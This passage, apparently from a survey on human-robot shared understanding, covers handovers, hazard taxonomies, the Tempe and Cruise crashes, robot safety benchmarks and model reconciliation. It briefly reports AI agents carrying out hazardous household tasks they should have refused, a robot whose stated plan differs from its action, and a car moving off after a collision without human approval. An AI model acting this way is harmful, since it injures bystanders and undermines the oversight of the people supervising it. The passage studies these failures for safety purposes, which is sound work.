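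In *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, a follow-up with similar findings, Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015) discuss using this kind of measure to detect human errors during a task. A sudden rise in the measure could show that the person has done something unexpected, but the robot would still have to find out whether they had made a mistake or changed their mind.

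The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of swapping roles. A person who does the robot's job also shows it exactly what to do, which gives it much more information than rating its actions "good" or "bad". The robot might have learned just as well from watching her do the drilling, even if the practice taught her nothing about the robot. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same demonstrations but let only one practise with the roles reversed.

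### Handing something over

In a relay race, the waiting runner starts running before the baton arrives. Klein and colleagues point out that a coach can't call the right moment from the side of the track, so the runners have to signal to each other.

Timing also matters when a robot hands a person a mug. Suppose the arm takes 2 seconds to reach the handover point and her hand takes 0.8 seconds. If she waits for the arm to stop before she moves, she gets the mug after 2.8 seconds. If she starts after 1.2 seconds, her hand and the mug arrive together after 2 seconds. She can save this time only if the arm's timing is regular. If the arm sometimes pauses to compute, she will be left holding out her hand, or will pull it back just as the mug arrives.

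The robot must also let go at the right time. If the gripper opens too early, the mug falls, and if it opens too late, she pulls against it and may spill the tea. "Got it" is weak evidence that she is ready, because she may say it while her fingers are still closing. A steady upward pull is better evidence, because it shows that she is taking the weight.

The partners must also settle who makes the last movement. In *A Virtual Mechanical Interaction Layer Enables Resilient Human-to-Robot Object Handovers* (2025), 16 people handed a cardboard box to a robot and moved the box once after the robot had set off. In two conditions, they were told to then hold still until the robot grasped it. In two others, they were told to wait for the robot to approach and then move the box to it. Without such instructions, both partners might move and bump into each other, or both might hold still, as they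 did over the kettle.

### When to interrupt

A partner who speaks up at the wrong moment can cause the mistake she was trying to prevent. Klein and colleagues cite research on aviation accidents in which interruptions played a part. For example, air traffic controllers asked pilots for information during a checklist, and the pilots then missed critical steps. A robot that needs to ask which biscuits to serve should wait until its partner has finished pouring boiling water, but it should speak at once if it notices that the cup is cracked.

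People also have to decide when to interrupt a robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a real robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm onto a better path whenever they saw fit. Each supervised 64 attempts by a robot that would have succeeded either 75% or 25% of the time without help. The robot's movements were legible, predictable or deliberately misleading, with ten people for each combination of success rate and movement.

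Wang and colleagues found that people were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from an incompetent robot and to give unnecessary ones to a competent robot. They had expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss its mistakes, and to correct the incompetent one needlessly. People were also more sensitive to poor behaviour by the competent robot when movements were legible or predictable. Fatigue may explain some of the missed corrections, since the incompetent robot needed help in 48 of its 64 attempts.

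Participants had good reason to correct the robot, because they believed that it was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, it followed fixed paths and everyone received the full payment. They still let mistakes pass. Many learning methods treat the absence of a correction as approval, so a robot using one would learn that a mistake was acceptable when a tired supervisor failed to correct it. The more often the robot failed, the more mistakes it might learn to treat as acceptable.

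## How differences in understanding lead to physical harm

Most differences between a person's and a robot's mental models never hurt anyone, because several more things have to go wrong before one causes an injury. For example, a woman might leave the kitchen counter to answer the door and come back while the robot's camera is pointing at the teapot, so the robot may not see her return.

1. *Divergence.* The robot's model still places her at the door, but she is standing beside the kettle.
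2. *Wrong prediction.* The robot predicts that nobody will be near the counter for the next few seconds. She predicts that it will keep still because she is there.
3. *Unsuitable or ill-timed action.* The robot swings the full kettle across the counter just as she reaches for a cup.
4. *No chance to correct.* When they notice, the kettle is already too close for the robot to stop or for her to pull her hand away.

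The probability of harm is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each given the ones before it. Suppose the robot has lost track of her in 20% of kettle movements, this leads to a wrong prediction half the time, a wrong prediction leads to a dangerous movement 30% of the time, and in 10% of those cases nobody can react in time. The result is

$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.003,$$

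or three scalds in every thousand movements. Halving any of the four numbers halves the scalds, so a designer can make the robot safer without improving its understanding at all, for example by slowing it down. The calculation covers only injuries that begin with a divergence. A kettle with a cracked handle can scald someone even if both partners are right about everything they could have known.

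Whether anyone can still correct the mistake depends on time:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

If a robot is moving a hot kettle that will reach a person's hand in 0.8 seconds, and she needs half a second to notice and another half to move, she gets burned. At half the speed, she has 1.6 seconds and avoids the burn. People may not notice some hazards until it is too late, as when a guest with a nut allergy bites into a biscuit that contains nuts.

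### Unpredictable is not the same as unsafe

A robot can be predictable and still be unsafe. A small robot vacuum cleaner that changes direction at random is hard to predict, but if it is light and slow, the worst it will do is bump someone's ankle. A robot that carries an open pot of boiling water through the children's play corner at six every evening is easy to predict, but it is unsafe. Announcing the route in advance would make it more predictable, but the water would still be hot enough to scald a child.

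A robot's predictability makes people safer when they can use it to keep out of the way. An adult who knows the robot will be handling a pot at six can stand somewhere else then, but a toddler can't.

### A taxonomy of robot hazards

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) groups the dangers of robots that can do many kinds of tasks into three categories: hazards that depend on context, misalignment, and misuse of or attacks on the robot. The first two can arise even when everyone means well.

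Contextual hazards range from physical to semantic. Physical safety means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe states, $U$. If $x_t$ is the physical state at time $t$, the requirement is

$$x_t \notin U \quad \text{for all } t.$$

Engineers have used this kind of definition for decades because a robot can measure how far its arm is from a person or how hard it is gripping.

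A semantic hazard depends on what things are and what people do with them. Two of the paper's examples are handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. A blueberry may be in the same place whether a baby or an adult is holding it, so the set of unsafe states has to vary with the context, $c_t$, and the requirement becomes $x_t \notin U(c_t)$. Nobody can list every context in advance. The harm also tends to come later than in a collision. For example, a blanket may take an hour to catch fire.

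Sinha and colleagues use "misalignment" for behaviour that violates the values of the people affected, or of society, although the user meant no harm. This definition looks at the robot's behaviour and doesn't compare its mental model with anyone else's. The mistake can lie in any of these places:

- *In the reasoning.* The robot plans something it shouldn't do, such as turning off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance.
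- *In the action.* The plan is fine but the movement isn't. A robot that plans to pick up a bag of crisps may succeed, but grip so hard that it crushes them.
- *Between the two.* The robot's stated plan and its movement disagree. It might write that it will leave the handle free for the person, then hold out the hot side of the mug. This category also includes doing the right thing for the wrong reason, which can hide a fault until conditions change.

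The distinction helps with repairs. A better plan won't save the crisps, because the robot already had a good plan.

Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen doesn't usually add that it mustn't mix bleach with ammonia, which produces toxic gas. Sinha and colleagues give this as an example of an unspoken expectation. A robot could violate it because it doesn't know that the two react. It then has a false belief about the situation, which that one fact would correct. A robot could also know about the reaction but put a clean floor ahead of the person's safety. It is then wrong about what the person wants, and the fact won't help. The person may also assume that a robot able to discuss cleaning products knows not to mix them, and so leave the room, even though they are the one most likely to stop it.

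A robot can also make people feel unsafe without harming them. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to behaviour people can't predict and inner workings they can't understand, and suggest legible motion and explanations as remedies. Fear is worth reducing, because a startled person may spill the tea herself, but it is a poor measure of danger, since a family could easily get used to the pot at six o'clock. The taxonomy is based on imagined cases, not experiments, so it identifies kinds of hazard but doesn't show how common each one is.

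### Tempe, 2018

Self-driving cars provide some of the most detailed public evidence of how these failures injure people, because official bodies investigate their accidents. Like household robots, these cars sense, predict and act, but they are much heavier and faster.

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the system perceived.

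| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | A vehicle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
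| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system detected her early enough but never identified her as a person crossing the road. It was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the label, so with each new label it lost the record of her steady movement towards the car's lane. Uber's operators had trained for this situation and told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. The operators and the system therefore had different models of how people behave on that road.

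The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had designed the system to delay braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. The system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake as hard as it was allowed to only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. By then, 0.2 seconds before impact, braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

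The braking limits and the system's wrong predictions about the pedestrian's path contributed more to the crash than the pause did. Uber limited the system's deceleration to 7 m/s², building up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. A rough calculation from these limits suggests that the system had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact to stop in time. If it had started at 1.2 seconds, with no pause, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. The car itself could have braked harder. At 0.92 g, the average deceleration that police thought possible on that road, braking instantly at 1.2 seconds would have stopped it at about the point of impact. The system had also spent about four seconds tracking her and wrongly predicting that she would stay out of the way.

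The operator began looking down 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. Her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip, and while the car was moving, she looked towards the bottom of the centre console 34% of the time. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only after it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact, and it named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. Uber's poor safety culture, the place where the pedestrian crossed and weak state oversight of testing also contributed.

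The recordings don't show what the operator believed about the car, but she behaved as though it could drive safely without her. The car's design, however, relied on her to handle emergencies.

### San Francisco, 2023

The Tempe system was wrong about what was going to happen. Five years later, a driverless taxi was wrong about what had just happened.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software had misclassified the crash as a side collision. Pulling over out of traffic makes sense after many collisions, and would have suited a side collision.

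*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two investigations. Nearly five seconds before the taxi hit the pedestrian, the paths it predicted for her and the other car were consistent with a collision between them, but it didn't account for that possibility. It later tracked her only intermittently. It could still have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

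The taxi stopped for only about a twentieth of a second before moving off. A wheel then spun because her body resisted the movement. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The taxi finally stopped because it detected a problem with its own motion, not because it recognised a person. If it had not detected the problem, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over. They saw the pedestrian land on its bonnet and heard the bumps. They understood what had happened almost at once, but the car acted before they could intervene. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed their approval to move. A rule to stay still after any collision until a person had checked would have protected her even if the software had never located her. Such a rule would sometimes leave a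 car blocking traffic unnecessarily. Cruise changed the software instead, and said that the new version would have kept the car still.

Cruise's staff then had trouble passing on what they knew. A lawyers' report that Cruise (2024) released found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Staff meant to let a video "speak for itself", but in three meetings a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody described the dragging aloud. In Clark and Brennan's terms for conversation, Cruise presented the information without getting evidence that anyone had understood it.

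### Sorting the causes

The table divides the causes of the two accidents by kind.

| Kind of cause | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of shared understanding | The car predicted that the woman would stay out of its lane; the car and its operator each relied on the other | The car mistook a person underneath it for a side impact; the remote staff knew better |
| Design | No allowance for crossing away from a crosswalk; discarded positions; restricted braking | Moved off after a collision without human approval |
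| Supervision | One distracted operator; infrequent checks on operators | Remote staff connected after the car had moved off |
| Equipment | The system reported no failures | Investigators identified no hardware or software faults |

False beliefs and design faults can overlap, because a bad design can produce a false belief. One way to tell whether a false belief mattered is to ask whether correct information would have changed the action. If the Tempe system had predicted the woman's path correctly, it would have braked, so its wrong prediction was a cause. If it had also detected that the operator was looking down, it would have done nothing differently, because Uber's design gave it no other response for an inattentive operator, which was a design fault.

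Both pedestrians were bystanders whom the vehicles failed to understand. The operator in Tempe and the remote staff in San Francisco were closer to being the vehicles' partners. The nearest case from ordinary robot work is the slow robot that operators forced up a rocky slope. That was also a failure of shared understanding, but it damaged only equipment.

The NTSB is investigating a more recent collision in which a driverless Waymo car left a student with minor injuries, and it has not determined the cause. The collision may have resulted from a false belief or a design fault, or it may have been unavoidable, so it is too early to count it as evidence for any of these explanations.

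### Testing whether robots recognise hazards

Researchers also try to find dangerous gaps in a robot's understanding before anyone gets hurt. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions and draws on real scenes and hospital injury reports. On questions based on the injury reports, two models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, scored about 90%, compared with 49% for random answers. Gemini scored 83.6% over the whole benchmark. At 90% accuracy, a household robot that made 20 such judgements a day would get about two wrong, though some of these mistakes would only be excessive caution.

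The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, covers more of the rare ways in which people get hurt, according to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). It also adds AI-generated videos and tasks that involve physical constraints. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, summarises the weaknesses that it revealed:

- Models understood hazards better from text than from video or when they had to act.
- No model reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot's body.
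- Small models that run on the robot itself did worse than large ones that run in the cloud.

The last weakness is a problem because a robot may need the small model precisely when it has no time to wait for a remote computer.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 and tests the planner that gives a VLA its instructions. Parada says the planner should refuse unsafe calls to the VLA, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person to step in when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu report gains for Google DeepMind's planner on separate tests of following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. The planner stopped a humanoid robot when someone was close and restarted it only once the area was clear. The company was testing its own product, but restarts are worth testing because a wrong one caused the dragging in San Francisco.

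Other benchmarks let a model act in a simulated home. SafeAgentBench has 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous, such as putting bread on the stove and turning the stove on. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of the openly hazardous tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that models tested on another benchmark, AgentSafe, perceived hazards well but almost never refused to go ahead. A robot can therefore understand a situation correctly and still act dangerously.

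A third benchmark, IS-Bench, tests risks that are closer to ordinary accidents. It contains 161 household scenes with 388 risks, and checks whether the agent takes each precaution at the right point in the task. Turning off the hob after wiping it, for example, would be too late. Prompting agents to think about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

Newer models do refuse some unsafe instructions. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models control of robot arms and four unsafe instructions. Four of the models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. That instruction is obviously alarming, so refusing it is weak evidence that a model would notice an ordinary hazard, such as a blanket on a heater. *LEASH* (2026) tests leading models on a wider set of hazards and proposes adding a separate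 safety layer to the robot, so that safety doesn't depend on the model alone.

In most of these tests, the danger is in the instruction or in a scene that the model can see. The cars in Tempe and San Francisco failed because their systems represented a person incorrectly, although nobody had given them a dangerous instruction. A test closer to these crashes would give a robot outdated information about the kitchen and record whether it looks again before it swings the kettle.

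*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) finds that benchmarks test how quickly a model responds to danger in simulations and videos, but not the full delay on a real robot. It also reports no known benchmark that scores how well real robots carry out what real users intend over repeated sessions. High scores on current tests are therefore weak evidence about how safe a person would be with a robot in her kitchen.

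### Would physical safeguards be enough?

People already work beside dangerous machines that understand nothing about them. Limits on speed and force, a safe distance and a stop button protect these workers even when person and machine are completely wrong about each other, because a slow, weak or distant robot arm can't hit anyone hard.

The required distance comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, and takes 0.1 seconds to detect a person and 0.3 seconds to brake steadily to a stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in that time. The arm covers 0.10 metres before it brakes and 0.15 metres while braking. It must therefore react when she is at least

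$$0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 \text{ metres}$$

away. At a quarter of the speed, with equally strong brakes, 0.31 metres is enough, and the arm carries a sixteenth of the energy. Nothing in this calculation depends on what she wants, knows or expects.

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, relies on such measures. Its current edition, from 2025, covers robots and the workplaces that use them, and sets out requirements for stopping, speed, separation and contact force. According to Parada, a key requirement in standards for robots that work alongside people is that the robot stops safely when someone comes too close. ISO 10218 doesn't cover household robots, but the same physics applies to their arms.

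The crash in Tempe supports this argument. The Volvo came with automatic emergency brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its brakes on, assuming perfect sensors. The car missed the woman in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The brakes did not rely on common ground with her or the operator, but they still had to detect that a person was on a collision course, so even a simple safeguard depends on roughly correct information about the situation.

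Physical safeguards work well against collisions, and a robot should have them no matter how well it understands its partner. They are much less effective against hazards that don't involve excessive speed or force.

| Hazard | Effect of limits on speed, force and distance |
|---|---|
| The arm swings into someone | They prevent the blow or soften it |
| The robot gives a hot mug to someone who thinks it is cool | Almost none, because the movement is slow and gentle and she reaches for the mug herself |
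| The robot crushes a bag of crisps | Little, because a grip too weak to hurt a hand can still crush crisps |
| The robot mixes bleach and ammonia | None, because pouring slowly produces the same gas |
| A vehicle moves off with a person underneath | Lower speed helps a little, but the vehicle shouldn't move at all |

Some tasks also conflict with the safeguards. A robot can't keep its distance while handing over a mug, because both partners have to hold the mug at once. Stopping can also be dangerous. If a robot freezes while pouring from a kettle, the water keeps coming out, and if it stops supporting someone it is helping out of a chair, that person may fall. A robot therefore needs to know what it is in the middle of doing to stop safely.

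Another weakness of a stop button is that somebody has to know when to press it. The operator in Tempe could have taken control at any moment by braking, steering or pushing down a red knob beside her. All of these controls worked, but she was looking at the console, and the car's only warning came a fifth of a second before the impact.

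## Finding and repairing differences, and how much sharing is enough

Repairing a mental model, like pressing a stop button, starts with somebody noticing that something is wrong.

### How partners notice a divergence

A divergence usually comes to light in one of these ways:

- *An unexpected action.* The robot carries the tea towards the hall when the person expected it to use the nearest doorway.
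- *A question.* She asks "Where did you put the oat milk?", which shows that she thinks the robot moved the carton.
- *A failed command.* She asks for the green mug, and the robot's model of the kitchen contains no green mug.
- *A scheduled check.* Before it pours, the robot says what it is about to do and waits for her to confirm.

A surprise is evidence of a divergence but doesn't prove one. Suppose the partners' models differ in some important way 5% of the time. The person then does something that has a 2% chance if their models match and a 40% chance if they differ. The probability that they differ is now

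$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.51.$$

The robot has good reason to ask what she is doing, but not to assume that she has made a mistake.

Surprises, questions and failed commands arise only after a difference in understanding has changed what a person or robot does or says. Some errors have no visible effect until they cause harm.

| Error | Why nobody notices | Check that would find it |
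|---|---|---|
| Both partners think the biscuits contain no nuts | Each does what the other expects | Read the label before serving |
| She thinks a hot mug is cool | She reaches for it normally until she touches it | State the temperature before letting go |
| She thinks the robot is moving slowly to be careful, but its gripper is failing | Slow movement fits both explanations | Report faults at the start of each job |

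The partners share a mistaken belief about the biscuits, so only outside evidence, such as the label, would reveal the mistake. Checks are most useful just before an irreversible step, such as pouring boiling water or serving food to a guest with an allergy.

### Explaining a detour

*Model reconciliation* means changing one or both partners' mental models until a disputed action or plan makes sense to both. The term comes from research on automated planning. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues pointed out that planning software usually justified a plan using its own model, which doesn't help a person whose model differs. In their version, only the person's model changes.

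The robot plans with a model $\mathcal{M}^R$, and the person judges the plan by her own model, $\mathcal{M}^H$. Each contains the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions, effects and cost of every action. Let $C(\pi, \mathcal{M})$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $\mathcal{M}$, and $C^*_{\mathcal{M}}$ the cost of the cheapest plan that works in that model. The robot's plan $\pi^*$ needs explaining when it is the best plan in the robot's model but not in hers:

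$$C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^R) = C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R}, \qquad C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^H) > C^*_{\mathcal{M}^H}.$$

An explanation is a set of changes that bring parts of her model into line with the robot's. It is *complete* if the robot's plan is optimal in her updated model, $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$:

$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}.$$

The robot looks for the smallest complete explanation, so that the person has as little as possible to take in. The later book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines an explanation as a model update that makes the robot's plan optimal for the person.

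Suppose the robot has to carry tea from the kitchen to the living room. The person knows three routes: 6 metres through the doorway, 8 metres across the terrace and 11 metres through the hall. She doesn't know that a guest's bag is blocking the doorway, that someone has locked the terrace door, that a chair has moved in the study, or that the bedroom rug is rolled up. The robot sets off through the hall, which looks to her like a pointless detour.

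| What the robot tells her | Best route in her updated model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Doorway, 6 m |
| The bag is blocking the doorway | Terrace, 8 m |
| The terrace door is locked | Doorway, 6 m |
| Both of these facts | Hall, 11 m |

The smallest complete explanation is therefore "there's a bag in the doorway and the terrace door is locked". The robot leaves out the chair and the rug because they don't affect the route.

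To find this set, the robot starts from her model and tries single changes, then larger combinations, checking each time whether its plan has become optimal. The search soon becomes slow as the number of differences grows. On one block-stacking problem, Chakraborti and colleagues' program took 18 seconds with three differences between the models and almost two hours with ten. The number of differences the robot must explain also varies. In two kinds of test problem, explaining one to three of the ten differences was enough, but problems about delivering goods required four or all five.

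A minimal explanation can also stop being enough when the person learns more about the robot. The Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may fall over. To a person who doesn't know this, tucking the arm looks like a wasted step, and "I have to tuck my arm in before I move" is enough to explain it. If they later learn that the robot must also crouch, the plan will puzzle them again unless they know that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch. The robot could avoid this by explaining both facts about crouching at the start.

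A year later, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested such explanations with people in a mock search-and-rescue task on a screen. Their paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, has the same main title as the earlier one. In one experiment, 22 people played the robot and explained its routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Most of those with no limit on length marked every difference between the maps, while most of those who had to use as little information as possible gave the smallest complete explanation.

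In another experiment, 27 people played the robot's commander and judged whether each of 12 routes was the best available. A correct answer earned 50 points, and asking for an explanation lost 5. People who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged the route correctly. Even when the route was already the best one on their own map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time, partly because the scoring rewarded caution and partly because people can't always work out the best route from a map. A robot that explains itself only when the two models differ would leave those people unsure.

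The robot can avoid explaining by doing what the person expects, but this may mean taking a worse route. Routes that were best on the robot's map scored 5.5 on average (lower is better) and took 2.5 changes to explain. Routes that matched people's expectations needed no explanation but scored 16, while compromise routes scored 8.5 and needed one change. These averages come from partly different maps, so they are only a rough guide to the trade-off. In the tea example, the robot can't take the expected route at all because it can't get past the bag.

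### When the robot is wrong

The method assumes that the robot's model is correct. If the guest has picked up the bag since the robot last looked, the robot will convince the person that the doorway is blocked, and both will walk the long way round. If the robot had not explained itself, her surprise could have exposed its mistake.

*Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) notes that a robot that knew its model was wrong would already have corrected it. Explaining can still reveal the error, because the person may reply that the bag is gone. The robot then needs a way to use her reply.

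The method also assumes that the robot knows what the person believes. If it wrongly thinks she knows about the locked terrace door, it will mention only the bag, and she will wonder why it didn't cross the terrace. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) replaces this assumption with a dialogue. The robot offers an explanation, the person says what she makes of it, and her answer helps the robot work out her model before it tries again. This approach still treats her model as an approximation of the robot's.

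Even under both assumptions, several explanations may tie for smallest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some of these explanations more than others, although the explanations are equivalent in theory. The number of facts in an explanation is therefore an imperfect measure of its usefulness.

### A robot that its user can contradict

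Moorman and colleagues proposed that corrections go in both directions. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built and tested a system that does this. It runs on a wheelchair with a robotic arm, which people with severe motor impairments control jointly with the software. The arm offers only actions that are possible according to its model, so one false entry can stop a user from picking up a mug right in front of her.

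The robot keeps a database of the kinds of object it knows, a *world model* of what it has located in the current scene, and a list of actions. The list marks each action as available or blocked and gives the missing condition for each blocked action. Besch and colleagues sort divergences by whether they concern objects or actions, and whether they are general or specific to the scene.

| | About objects | About actions |
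|---|---|---|
| In general | She thinks the robot knows what a pineapple is, but it doesn't | She thinks it can cut an apple, but it has no training in cutting |
| In the present scene | She thinks it has located the purple mug, but it hasn't | She thinks it can pour into a mug now, but its model doesn't show that it is holding the flask |

There may also be no divergence at all, as when she asks why the robot can't do something that it can do. When she asks a question such as "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", a language model picks out the action and the object and goes through the robot's records:

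1. It looks for the object in the database. If the object isn't there, the robot says that it doesn't know this kind of object.
2. It looks for the action among those available now. If it finds the action, the robot answers that it can do it after all.
3. It looks for the object in the world model. If the object isn't there, the robot says that it hasn't located one.
4. It looks for the action among those that are blocked. If it finds the action, the robot names the missing condition. Otherwise the robot says that it hasn't learned the action.

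The user can accept the answer or contradict it. If she says "But the microwave is open!", the system changes its record from closed to open. If she insists that a missing object is there, a vision-language model looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view. If it finds no match, or the move doesn't help, the system adds the object anyway and asks her to record its position by steering the gripper to it. She can't repair general gaps this way, because teaching the robot a new object or action usually takes an expert.

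The researchers first gave the real robot two series of commands and questions, and it answered every question correctly. They then ran 40 recorded episodes three times each on a digital copy of the robot, which produced 120 conversations. One of the researchers and a language model each judged whether the answers were right, and the accuracy figures are averages of their verdicts.

| Task | Episodes | Accuracy |
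|---|---|---|
| Explain that an object is missing from the world model | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which condition an action is missing | 11 | 78.8% |
| The same, with a dictionary of unusual names | 11 | 92.4% |
| Suggest how to recover when the robot hasn't located an object | 16 | 78.1% |

Many of the wrong explanations came from unusual names in the robot's records. The records listed a kitchen cabinet as "ikea_bagganas", after the product, and the language model sometimes interpreted this as an IKEA bag. The dictionary fixed most of these errors, but the researchers wrote it after looking at failures in the same 11 episodes, so the improvement might be smaller in a new kitchen. Most of the wrong recovery suggestions told the user to move the wheelchair the wrong way. The researchers attributed these errors to the model's poor spatial reasoning.

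The judging may also have been a little generous because the same language model produced and judged the answers, although its judgments closely matched the researcher's. The results show that the system can usually find the right entry in its own records. Besch and colleagues didn't run a user study, so they didn't test whether people who depend on such an arm would understand its explanations or get more done with them.

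### When the user is wrong

A user who can correct a robot's false beliefs can also overwrite its true ones. Suppose the robot is right about whether the microwave is open 90% of the time and the user is right 95% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, and the door is open half the time. If the robot's record says "closed" and she says "open", the probability that she is right is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} \approx 0.68.$$

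When a person and a robot disagree, the person is more likely to be right. But she is wrong in about a third of these disagreements, even though she makes mistakes only 5% of the time overall. A disagreement happens only when one of them is wrong, so it is a reason to doubt both.

If the robot accepts her word and the door is closed, it may push a full mug into the glass. It could look again before moving. If a second, independent look also shows a closed door, the probability that she is right falls to 19%. The robot should then tell her what it sees. If she still says the door is open, it should move slowly enough to feel the door before anything spills.

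The system that Besch and colleagues built trusts the user even when the camera image shows no sign of the object she describes, and with good reason. The camera may have a poor view, and a person who can't reach the mug herself shouldn't lose the use of the robot arm because of a software error. She will also notice if nothing is there when she steers the gripper to the object. But she has no such check when she changes the state of the microwave, and the researchers don't list user mistakes among the system's limitations.

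When a person corrects a robot about what she wants, the robot should accept the correction, because she is the authority on that. She is also a good witness about facts such as whether a door is open, but she can be wrong. For corrections about facts, a safer system could keep the robot's old belief alongside hers, act on hers when a mistake would be easy to undo, and check first when it wouldn't.

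### Should the robot's model be readable?

The user could contradict the robot because its beliefs were stored in records that software could find and put into words. Kwok, Fernando and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that robots that work with people should generally have such an *explicit world model*. It would hold the robot's current interpretation of its surroundings and people's intentions, and the robot would keep updating it from speech, gaze, gestures and movement. In their view, a robot's reliability depends on what the people around it want and expect, so developers can't guarantee it by verifying a model in advance, and the people and robot have to establish it as they work together. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own.

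The main alternative is end-to-end control by a single network, such as a VLA. Its strongest advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance what the robot should represent. Kwok and colleagues concede that most symbolic models are built by hand and can't scale to real-world complexity. A network can also respond to things that aren't on any predefined list, such as how the tea is sloshing. Any translation into symbols can lose information, as when a planner omits "slowly" or a cabinet is mislabeled as a bag.

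The argument for an explicit model is that a person can find and correct a single false belief. An end-to-end network has no "microwave: closed" entry to correct, though the person can rephrase her request or the developers can retrain the network. Besch and colleagues also asked a vision-language model to explain the robot's failures from the camera image, without access to the robot's records. It did considerably worse than the full system in every test. A camera image can show a mug on the table, but not that the robot has failed to register it.

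The two approaches can work together. Some of the systems that Kwok and colleagues favour already combine language models with logical ones. A robot could keep explicit records of facts that people are likely to dispute or need for their safety, such as what is hot and who is in the room, and leave the details of gripping and pouring to a learned policy. This helps only if the records affect what the arm does. Developers can test this by changing a single record. If they mark a mug as hot and the robot still holds out the hot side to the user, correcting its records will reassure her but not make her safer.

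### Two generals and a messenger

Partners who can read and correct each other's beliefs still have to decide when they have shared enough. Common knowledge, in which each knows that the other knows, and so on without end, is unrealistic to require when messages can get lost. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains why with a puzzle called the *coordinated attack problem*.

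Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack at the same time, but if only one attacks, he will lose. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured.

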